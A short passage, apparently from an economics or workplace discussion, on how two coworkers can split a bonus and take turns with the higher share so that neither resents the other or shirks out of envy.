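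But the loser still gets a third of the winner's payoff for the same work, and has a good case for 4 if the bid is worth 20. If the two people work together regularly, they can take turns with the higher bonus, so both earn the same over a year. Each then has little to resent, and the lower-paid person has less motive to shirk out of envy.
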